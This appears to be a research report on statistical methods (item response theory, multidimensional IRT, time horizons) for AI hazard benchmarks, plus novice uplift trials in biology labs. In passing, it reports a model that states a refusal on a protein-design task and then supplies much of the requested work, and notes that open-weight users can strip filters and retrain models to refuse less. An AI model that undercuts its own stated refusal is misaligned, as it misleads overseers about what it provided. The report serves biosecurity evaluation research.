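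The bottom row contains some of the best items for comparing frontier models. Suppose only GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, the three models with the highest biology scores, pass a biology question. The formula gives it a difficulty of 6.62, the same as a question that nobody passes. At that difficulty, even a model with an ability of 1.5 has a 25.4% chance of success, so the three correct answers count as lucky guesses. When the program estimates abilities, a success on this item has about one fortieth the weight of a success on an item of difficulty 0.

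A calibration that accounted for which models passed would give a very different difficulty. With FUSE's twelve biology abilities and the same curve, a difficulty of about 2.1 best fits a result in which the top three models pass and the other nine fail. If the three models had passed by luck, they could have been any three of the twelve.

The formula has a milder problem in the middle of the range. It is exact only if all the panel's models have the same ability, and FUSE's models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5. With FUSE's twelve chemistry abilities, the models' average chance of success on an item with a true difficulty of 2 corresponds to a difficulty of 1.64, and an item with a true difficulty of −2 comes out at −1.58. The formula therefore shrinks difficulties towards the middle by about a fifth, before any error from having only twelve answers.

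### What the FUSE scale adds to plain accuracy

In FUSE, unlike in an ordinary 1PL, two models with the same number of correct answers can have different abilities, because the guessing floor reduces the weight of a correct answer on a very hard item. In biology, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 78.4% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 78.2%, but Opus 4.8 has the lower ability, −0.37 against −0.29. More of Opus 4.8's correct answers must have been on hard items, and it must have failed more of the easy ones. The difference in ability is smaller than either model's standard error.

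Reversals like this are rare. The rank correlation between ability and plain accuracy is 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry, so in chemistry the percentage correct ranks these models in exactly the same order as the fitted scale.

The high correlation between accuracy and the scale scores also weakens the main check on the scale. A model's own answers affect the item difficulties used to score it, so Jin and colleagues repeated the calibration leaving one model out. The rank order hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry. But plain accuracy, which doesn't depend on the calibration, already determines almost the whole order, so the check could hardly have failed even if the difficulties were badly wrong. A harder test would be to calibrate the items on some models and then predict which items the held-out models pass.

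FUSE's standard errors are more useful because they show how many of the items help measure a model. GPT-5.5 has a biology ability of 1.59 with a standard error of 0.139, which corresponds to total information of about 52. A four-choice item with discrimination 1 contributes 0.15 to that total when its difficulty equals the model's ability. Under FUSE's assumptions, about 345 such questions would measure GPT-5.5 as precisely as all 1,938 biology questions. In chemistry, the figure is about 520 out of 1,835. Most of the questions are therefore redundant for measuring the strongest model, although they may help measure weaker ones.

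Even with so many questions, the highest-scoring models are close together. GPT-5.5 is 0.39 logits ahead of GPT-5.4 in biology, about twice the standard error of the difference. GPT-5.4 is 0.16 logits ahead of Kimi-K3, less than one standard error. Jin and colleagues calculated these errors as if the difficulties were known. Allowing for the noise in pass rates from only twelve models added a median of 0.03 to 0.04 logits, and 0.19 logits at the clipped lower end. This adjustment doesn't account for the fixed slopes, the squeezing or the arbitrary value in the bottom row.

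GPT-3.5-Turbo is the weakest of the twelve models in chemistry, with 44.0% correct. Its estimated ability is −4.09, which is 5.3 logits below GPT-5.5, but this gap shouldn't be read as a measured distance. No item has a difficulty between −6.62 and −2.08, so the program places GPT-3.5-Turbo in an empty stretch whose length depends on the choice of 0.999.

Comparisons between the two subjects also need care. According to Jin and colleagues, eight of the twelve models score higher in biology than in chemistry. The formula calculates difficulties in each subject as though the panel's average ability there were zero, so a higher biology score means only that a model compares better with the other eleven in biology than in chemistry. The scores can't show whether the models as a group know more biology or more chemistry. In plain accuracy, eleven of the twelve do better on the biology questions,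 but those questions may be easier.

These difficulties are all specific to one version of the test and one panel. For future versions, the team plans to keep a fixed set of old questions and use them to put the new questions on the same scale. So far they have tried this only on synthetic data.

### The questions about hazards

Jin and colleagues sorted FUSE's questions with the help of a model, classing 304 as hazard-specific and the other 3,469 as prerequisite science. They argue, reasonably, that prerequisite science is what a non-expert attacker lacks, but a scale built on it could rank models differently from one built on hazardous knowledge.

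To check, they computed accuracy on the 304 questions alone. Eleven of the twelve models did worse on them than on the full test, by up to 7.3 percentage points. The rank correlation with the full test was 0.93. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from fourth on the full test to first, with 79.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (78.6%) and GPT-5.5 (78.0%). They note that the 1.3-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, the previous leader, is within the sampling error of a 304-question test.

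The correlation of 0.93 depends heavily on the three weakest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which take the last three places in the same order on both lists. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.82 for the remaining nine. Jin and colleagues also report accuracy on 138 questions that they class as more directly enabling. Its correlation with the full test is about 0.83 for all twelve models and 0.60 for the strongest nine. Some of this drop is noise, because a score on 138 questions has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. Still, the full test is much better at distinguishing old models from new ones than at ranking the new ones.

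DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounts for much of the change. It trails GPT-5.5 by 4.4 points on the full test but leads by 1.3 on the 304 questions and by 6.6 on the 138. It may know more about hazardous chemistry, but GPT-5.5 may also have declined to answer some of the more hazardous questions, which FUSE would count as wrong. Refusals are unlikely to explain every such drop. Claude 3 Haiku loses 16.8 points between the full test and the 138 questions, more than any other model, yet it refused or left blank only 3% of the open-ended technical queries in another part of FUSE.

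The check also provides very little evidence about biology. Of the 304 questions, 265 are in chemistry and only 39 are in biology, out of 1,938 biology questions in total. "Hazard-specific" is also a broad label. The team classified 137 of the questions as chemical safety, 108 as toxicology and 32 as biosafety. Three concern the enhancement of pathogens, two concern chemical warfare agents, and none concern toxin production or delivery. The biology score in FUSE is therefore close to a general biology score.

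### Refusals and empty replies

Anyone who fits an item response model to a hazard test has to decide how to score questions that an AI model doesn't answer. Jin and colleagues enter a 0 in the response matrix for replies that are wrong, empty or impossible for their program to interpret.

Scoring blocked replies as wrong makes an item look harder. If ten of the twelve models would answer a question correctly but a safety filter blocks three of those replies, the pass rate falls from 10 out of 12 to 7 out of 12, and FUSE's formula moves the difficulty from −1.25 to 0.22. The seven models still marked correct get credit for a harder item, so their estimated abilities rise a little, while the estimates for the three blocked models fall. An empty reply lowers a model's expected score more than guessing would, because a guess is right a quarter of the time.

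The effect could be large for some of the models in FUSE. In a separate part of the study, another model tried to draw out hazardous content over five rounds of conversation, and Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 gave empty replies in 68% to 79% of the turns. They also gave empty replies to 13.5% to 19.5% of a set of single technical queries. Jin and colleagues suspect a filter at the provider, since the replies disappeared without an error message. They don't report how many replies to the knowledge questions were empty, but the share was probably lower because those questions are much milder.

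Even a low rate of empty replies could matter. Opus 4.5 answered 84.7% of the biology questions correctly, and its successor Opus 4.8 only 78.4%, although Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.5 in chemistry. Opus 4.8's biology ability is 1.14 logits lower. The only other drop between successive releases in a family is about 0.7 logits, in chemistry from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 know the same amount of biology and Opus 4.5 answered everything, empty replies to about 7% of the questions would explain the whole drop in biology. Opus 4.8 also failed easy items, which makes its ability low for its accuracy and fits this explanation. A real loss of knowledge would fit too, and only a count of the empty replies could show which explanation is right.

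SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biosecurity tests, reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which are accuracies on the questions that a model didn't refuse. Excluding refusals can reverse a ranking. On World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 open questions on rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the time, and the GPT-5.5 version refused 4.9% of the time. Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's score to about 48%, while the GPT-5.5 version would stay above 50%.

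Claude Opus 4 is an extreme case because it refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens. Its corrected score was higher than the GPT-5.5 version's 64.7%, but counting refusals as failures would put it below 10%. Both scores are poor estimates of what Opus 4 knows. The corrected score rests on a small and probably unrepresentative set of questions, since a model is more likely to answer the harmless ones, and the lower score mostly measures the model's safeguards.

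Item response theory can correct for refusals better than a simple percentage can. An evaluator can calibrate the items on models that answer everything, treat a refusing model's refusals as missing, and estimate its ability from the rest. If the model answered only easy questions, the estimate would account for their low difficulty, and the standard error would reflect how few there were. This works only if, among questions of equal difficulty, a model is as likely to refuse one it could answer as one it couldn't. That may well not hold for hazard questions, because a model that understands a question better is also more able to recognise its danger. It may therefore refuse mostly where it knows the answer, which would make its estimated ability too low.

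It also isn't always clear what counts as a refusal. In one of SecureBio's agentic tasks on protein design, every run of the GPT-5.5 version contained a statement of refusal, yet its average score was above zero. The model would decline, suggest a safer alternative and then supply much of what the original task required. Dropping those runs as refusals discards evidence of capability. Formatting can also affect scores. Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's own CWM sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used a language model to extract the intended option before scoring. FUSE would have given a 0 to any reply its program couldn't read.

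The cleanest way to deal with refusals is to prevent them during the test. OpenAI switched off its API's biological content filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and the version tested refused none of the questions on virology and molecular biology. FUSE used ordinary commercial access, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing in 28% of the turns in FUSE's adversarial conversations. The prompts were very different, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

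Counting refusals as failures is right for measuring what a member of the public can get from a product with working safeguards, but wrong for measuring the knowledge in the model. Someone deciding whether to release weights needs to measure that knowledge, because users of open weights can bypass a provider's filter entirely and can retrain the model to refuse less.

### How much room current tests have left

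Meta's 2026 report gives scores for a subset of the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the public four-choice test of dual-use knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick scored 70.5%, Qwen3-Coder 69.0%, CWM 63.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.4%, each with a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, the best knew about 61% of the answers and the worst about 49%, so the questions are far from saturated for these models. All four are open-weight models well below the frontier, so their scores don't show whether the strongest models still miss enough questions for the test to separate them.

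Surprisingly, of the four models, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP score but solved the fewest Cybench challenges, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest WMDP score but solved the most. Four models are too few to support a general conclusion, but an evaluator who used one test in place of the other would have ranked these models in reverse order.

The 75 public multiple-choice questions in FUSE's small cyber trial were much easier. DeepSeek-V3 answered all of them correctly, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from March 2023, each missed one. Jin and colleagues didn't fit an item response model to these answers, which had almost no variation to model, with only two errors in 225.

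Sources disagree about whether biology benchmarks are saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* states that the publicly documented biorisk benchmarks have "all rapidly saturated", including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) classes a set of long-form questions on biological threats as saturated, but not the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge. Frontier models score about 52% on the VCT, and human experts about 22%.

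Part of the disagreement may be over what the word means, since that depends on the test's purpose. The GPT-5.5 version that scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026 beat every expert who had taken it, so the test has little further use for showing whether models have reached expert level. It still seems to have plenty of room for ranking models, because the best model fails almost half the questions.

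An average of 52% on the VCT doesn't guarantee that the test can separate strong models. The average would be the same if every strong model always passed the same 168 of the 322 questions and always failed the other 154. SecureBio reports a margin of error of ±0.3 points. If that is a standard error over about ten runs, the model gets most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, because an even chance on every question would give a standard error of about 0.9 points. Only the results per question for several strong models would show whether they fail the same ones.

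The VCT has one advantage over WMDP and FUSE, because its multiple-response format requires a model to select all the correct statements and no others. With five statements, for example, random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, so very hard questions lose much less information to guessing than four-choice questions do.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI and a US government centre for AI standards have developed DualChem, a newer test of 600 questions on chemistry with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training. Those models would make a panel about two and a half times the size of FUSE's, and Scale could release a table of which questions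 each model got right without revealing the questions themselves.

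## Whether the items that separate models measure hazardous capability

An item with high discrimination separates models on whatever the test's items have in common. On a biology test this might be knowledge of biology, but it might also be careful reading or the ability to reason through several steps. The fitting program uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, not the text of the questions. If someone added twenty hard logic puzzles to WMDP, and the models that knew the most biology were also the best at logic, the puzzles would get high discriminations. Their statistics would not show that they have nothing to do with weapons.

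RAND's taxonomy of tasks and FUSE's list of 304 hazard-specific questions both address this problem through judgments about the items' content. A statistical approach is to fit a model in which more than one ability can explain the answers.

### Multidimensional item response theory

Multidimensional item response theory (MIRT) gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

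$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d)}}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how much each ability matters for the item, and $d$ is how easy the item is. With only one ability, the formula reduces to the 2PL, where $d = -ab$.

In this invented example, the two abilities are general reasoning and knowledge of pathogens. The reasoning item has a discrimination of 1.5 on reasoning and 0.2 on knowledge, the knowledge item has these values reversed, and $d$ is −1.5 for both items.

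| Model | General reasoning | Pathogen knowledge | Chance on the reasoning item | Chance on the knowledge item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| X | 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The answers from models X and Y show that the items measure different things. If the panel contained only models like W and Z, whose two abilities rise together, both items would have a discrimination of 1.7 and no analysis of the answers could tell them apart. This is a concern for language models because their scores on many benchmarks seem to be highly correlated across domains, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems.

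An exploratory analysis takes the response matrix, without any labels for the items, and looks for the abilities that best explain it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, fits item response models with one to ten dimensions and compares how well they predict answers left out of the fit. It also warns that the extra dimensions come without labels. An analyst has to name each one by looking at which items depend on it. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of one ability for every AI model, and of the matching discrimination for every item, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

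Analysts can also choose the dimensions beforehand. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) splits ability on tests with pictures into base, visual, textual and joint components. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that each item depends only on the ability its benchmark measures. They point out that a harm item that also rewarded truthfulness would break this assumption, and the benchmark's ability estimate would then mix the two abilities. The assumption would be hard to defend for WMDP, where a model can answer from knowledge or by reasoning.

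### What BenchMIRT found about WMDP

The largest analysis of this kind to include a hazard benchmark is *BenchMIRT* (2026), by the American non-profit research institute Ai2. It used the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning. The other ten, including WMDP, come from the safety tests for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, but it found two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

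The table shows how some of the benchmark scores correlate with the two estimated abilities.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
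| WildJailbreak | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous dual-use knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

WMDP's correlation with general reasoning is negative because Ai2 counts it as a success when a model refuses or fails to provide the dangerous knowledge, so a model that knows a lot gets a low score. With the usual scoring, where a correct answer counts as a success, the correlation would be about +0.89, which is higher than for four of the six benchmarks meant to test general reasoning.

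HarmBench and WildJailbreak give high scores to models that refuse harmful requests, yet both correlate at −0.90 with the safety dimension, so higher values on that dimension indicate less safe models. WMDP's correlation of 0.21 with it is not significant by Ai2's standard of p < 0.01, which requires a correlation of about 0.26 with 100 models. Its p-value would be about 0.04, so "no significant correlation" here means a weak and uncertain one. If MMLU-Pro were scored backwards, its correlations would be −0.97 and 0.21, almost the same pair as WMDP's, so in this panel WMDP behaves much like a general reasoning test with the scoring reversed.

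Ai2's safety dimension mostly reflects whether a model complies with harmful requests, while WMDP tests what the model knows. A knowledgeable model can be well or badly safeguarded, so WMDP can still be relevant to safety despite the weak correlation. The weak correlation also suggests that refusals explain little of the variation in WMDP scores among these models. If they explained a lot, the models that refuse most on HarmBench should also have done clearly better under Ai2's scoring of WMDP.

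Some independent evidence suggests that the fitted dimensions capture something real. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held out, compared with 70% for a simpler method that uses only each model's average on the benchmark. However, the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly held-out questions.

The models in the panel date from March 2025 or earlier, so the correlation may differ for current models. The dimensions also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Only one of the 16 benchmarks, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge, so a separate hazard dimension is less likely to emerge, and its absence is only weak evidence that none exists. WMDP's questions also helped define the reasoning dimension, which should inflate the correlation a little.

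A correlation for the whole benchmark may also hide a minority of questions that depend on something more specific. Ai2 found such groups in other benchmarks. For example, HarmBench's questions about reproducing copyrighted text are much less related to safety than the rest of that benchmark. Ai2 has released the final fitted model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so other researchers could look for similar groups in WMDP.

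### Does a hazard test add anything to a test of general ability?

The 0.89 could mean that WMDP is mostly redundant. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks for this by summarizing the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability benchmarks as a single number per model, which captured about 71% of the variation, and correlating that number with scores on safety benchmarks. For comparison, the paper gives a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. By these comparisons, WMDP is hardly distinct from general ability, and an evaluator could predict most of its result from existing tests.

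"Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary capability progress as safety progress. WMDP is hard to use for safetywashing because more capable models score worse under Ai2's scoring. Ren and colleagues interpret a negative correlation as a sign that models become less safe as they become more capable.

This fits the other reading, that we should expect hazard scores to correlate with general ability. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help finding errors, adapting instructions and combining information, and a model that reasons better is more useful for all of these. There would be reason to doubt a hazard test whose scores had no relation to general ability.

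The correlation can't support this second reading by itself, because a test of difficult questions about the history of cooking would probably correlate with general reasoning too. The claim that general ability makes a model more dangerous is about what people can do with the model, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the response matrix.

The claim of redundancy is too strong, partly because a correlation depends on how widely the models differ. Frontier models differ much less in general ability than a panel of 100 models of all sizes. If their spread were a third as large, and WMDP scores scattered around the trend as much as before, the correlation between WMDP scores and general ability would fall from 0.89 to about 0.55. The correlation for FUSE's hazard-specific questions dropped similarly once the weakest models were left out. For frontier models, which evaluators care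 most about, a hazard test may therefore add more information than the correlation of 0.89 suggests.

The correlation also describes models trained in the usual way. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, or trains a finished model to forget hazardous material, a test of general reasoning might show no change, and only a test of hazardous knowledge would show whether the intervention worked. A general test would also miss the more worrying reverse case, a model of modest general ability with extra training on pathogens.

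WMDP adds little to the ranking of ordinary models from weak to strong, but it is still needed for models whose hazardous knowledge is unusually high or low for their general ability.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Whether a higher score means more danger depends on what people can achieve with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the randomized trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic,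 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the language model group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In cell culture, 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

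This matters for item statistics because Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, including SecureBio's VCT. According to METR, one of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Many VCT questions must therefore have separated o3 from weaker models, but access to o3 and similar models did not detectably change how many novices finished the core tasks.

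The trial could still have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a higher share of the group with language models reached the step. The pooled estimate is compatible with no benefit or a moderate one, but probably rules out a very large one for these models and users.

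A chain of tasks also differs from the MIRT formula above, in which a high value on one ability makes up for a low value on another. In a laboratory, excellent cell culture can't make up for failed cloning. Suppose a novice has success chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 on three independent steps, and so a 5.6% chance of completing all three. Raising the first chance to 0.9 increases the overall chance to only 7.2%, but raising the second to 0.4 doubles it to 11.2%. An item about the second step would therefore be far more relevant to harm than an equally discriminating item about the first. Discrimination doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on how models answer the items, not on where people get stuck.

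### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the trial's result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing laboratory work. Written questions can test this skill only partly. If its absence were the whole explanation, even a perfect set of benchmark items would be of little use for measuring the danger from novices.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. Before the hands-on part of the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, a problem that someone can solve entirely on a computer. In the group with language models, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several pieces, only some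 of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of all 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose the right plan. A large part of the failure came before any test of manual skill, although the 21% figure makes the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know how the others would have done at the bench with the right plan, and people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they often quickly produced answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

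In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for this. They had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without language models succeeded at it.

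This is fairly encouraging for benchmark design, because computer-based items can test some of the obstacles that stopped novices. A question that asks a model to choose the right materials for an assembly would test one of them directly. The wording would matter, though. Experts usually write benchmark questions and use technical terms, while novices may leave out crucial details. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do, so an earlier model might have answered an expert's question correctly but failed when a novice asked. The 2026 models also no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit.

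### Novices answering benchmark questions

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a project of Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect, but on computer-based tasks. Novices worked on questions and tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without scientific training answered the written questions, alternating between having access to language models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with a technical background and programming experience did the longer agentic tasks, each under just one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

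Access to language models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Results on the three multiple-response tests written by SecureBio compare the novices with other groups.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with language models | Experts with internet only |
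|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

Language models alone often outscored the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Novices therefore don't get the full benefit of a model's capability, even when the task is only to answer questions.

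The models were largely the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores as their outcome, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate danger. If a model can answer a VCT question, it isn't surprising that a person who can ask the model will do better on the same question. The study shows that novices can obtain much of the knowledge that the items test, and almost 90% of those with access gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. It can't show that the knowledge would help them do anything other than answer the items.

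On one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design task, novices with language models did no better than those without. The two groups scored 53.4% and 58.2% respectively, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no real difference. They suspect that the task was too easy without a model because all the participants had received the scientific paper it was based on. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions also weakens this result. Even so, it illustrates that how much a model helps depends on what other resources the person has, which no statistic from a panel of models can measure.

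### What validating an item would require

Neither study can validate any individual item. To show that an item is relevant to harm, researchers would need to test whether people get further with models that pass it than with models that fail it. In the laboratory trial, participants with access to language models could use any of those available and switch between them. The trial therefore compared only having language models with not having them, and its outcome can't distinguish between the items that those models passed. Records of who used which model don't solve this, because participants chose the models themselves.

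Randomly assigning people to different models would help, but the trial would have to be very large if the outcome were completing the whole sequence. Researchers would need roughly 430 people per model to distinguish a completion rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power. The trial with 153 people cost $1.9 million, according to METR, although most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is comparatively simple.

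Intermediate steps are a more practical outcome to measure because many more people reach them. Researchers could turn the choice of DNA pieces into a benchmark item, test each model on it repeatedly with prompts written by novices, and then see whether novices assigned to the models that usually pass also choose correctly. This would validate the item for one step and one kind of user, but it wouldn't show how much that step contributes to harm, which also depends on obtaining materials, avoiding detection and wanting to cause harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that even if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

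## Whether items that are hard for people are hard for models

If every current model fails an item, evaluators can't tell from the models' answers how far it exceeds their abilities, so they often use people to estimate its difficulty. They ask experts to rate the item, count how many experts succeed on it, or time a skilled person doing it. Evaluators who use any of these measures assume that items are hard for models in roughly the same order as they are for people.

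Ratings take the least effort to collect, but using them assumes that an expert can judge how hard an item is without doing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared such judgments with measured times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The annotators' estimates were too low for the easiest bugs. This is probably why AI progress looked about twice as fast on this benchmark as on tasks where most of the human times were measured.

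The share of experts who succeed on an item is a pass rate computed over people rather than models, so it depends on who took the test. It also depends on the time limit and the pay, since an expert who gets bored and gives up counts the same as one who can't do the task.

Human completion time has a natural unit and no upper limit, so it can place a month-long task above a day-long one even if no model can do either. But the time depends on whom the evaluator measures. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few issues from their own code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor 93, while three AI models made almost no progress in 31 runs. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, but the maintainers' times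 did not.

### METR's time horizon as an item response model

Kwa and colleagues, who work at METR, turned human time into a measure of ability called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from one-second choices to projects of up to 30 hours. A task's length $t$ is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The chance that a model with time horizon $h$ succeeds is

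$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

This is the 2PL with two changes. METR fixes the difficulty $b$ in advance at $\ln t$ instead of estimating it from the models' answers, so ability becomes $\ln h$. The slope $\beta$ varies by model instead of by item.

In March 2026, METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6 were close to a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. With a 12-hour horizon and a one-hour task, $\ln 12 - \ln 1$ is 2.48. Multiplying by the slope of 0.6 gives 1.49, which corresponds to an 82% chance of success under the formula.

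| Task length for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The model succeeds with probability $p$ on tasks of length $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. For $p = 80\%$, this is about 71 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Holding the difficulties fixed avoids some of the problems of ordinary calibration. METR can fit each model separately, so adding stronger models to the panel doesn't change the other models' scores. A task that every model passes or fails still has a finite difficulty. However, all tasks of the same length get the same difficulty, and no task has its own discrimination parameter. The method therefore can't identify which eight-hour tasks separate strong models, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they give up item information for individual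 tasks.

If each model has its own slope, the ranking can also depend on the chosen success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1 would rank below the model in the example at that success rate, but its 80% horizon would be two and a half hours, more than twice the other model's. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted best. This curve is Rasch's 1PL with known difficulties, and it gives the same ranking at every success rate.

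The logarithm of the time a task takes people predicts how hard the task is for models. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, it accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate, but much of this comes from the very wide range of task lengths. If the tasks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, with the same scatter around the trend throughout, human time would account for only about a quarter of the variation among tasks of one hour or more, which are the ones that matter for frontier models.

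Kwa and colleagues also found that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models. After controlling for length, they found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment or limited resources. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the model had to work out a hidden function and had reason to use few probes.

### Few long tasks and uncertain times

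Few tasks are hard enough to separate the strongest models, and the difficulties of those tasks are the least certain. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on this set, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On the older set, which had 14 long tasks, the upper bound was 1,268 minutes. Adding long tasks narrowed the interval considerably, but its upper bound is still more than twice the estimate.

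The task times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. If a task listed at 12 hours really takes three, the model in the worked example has a 70% chance of passing it instead of 50%.

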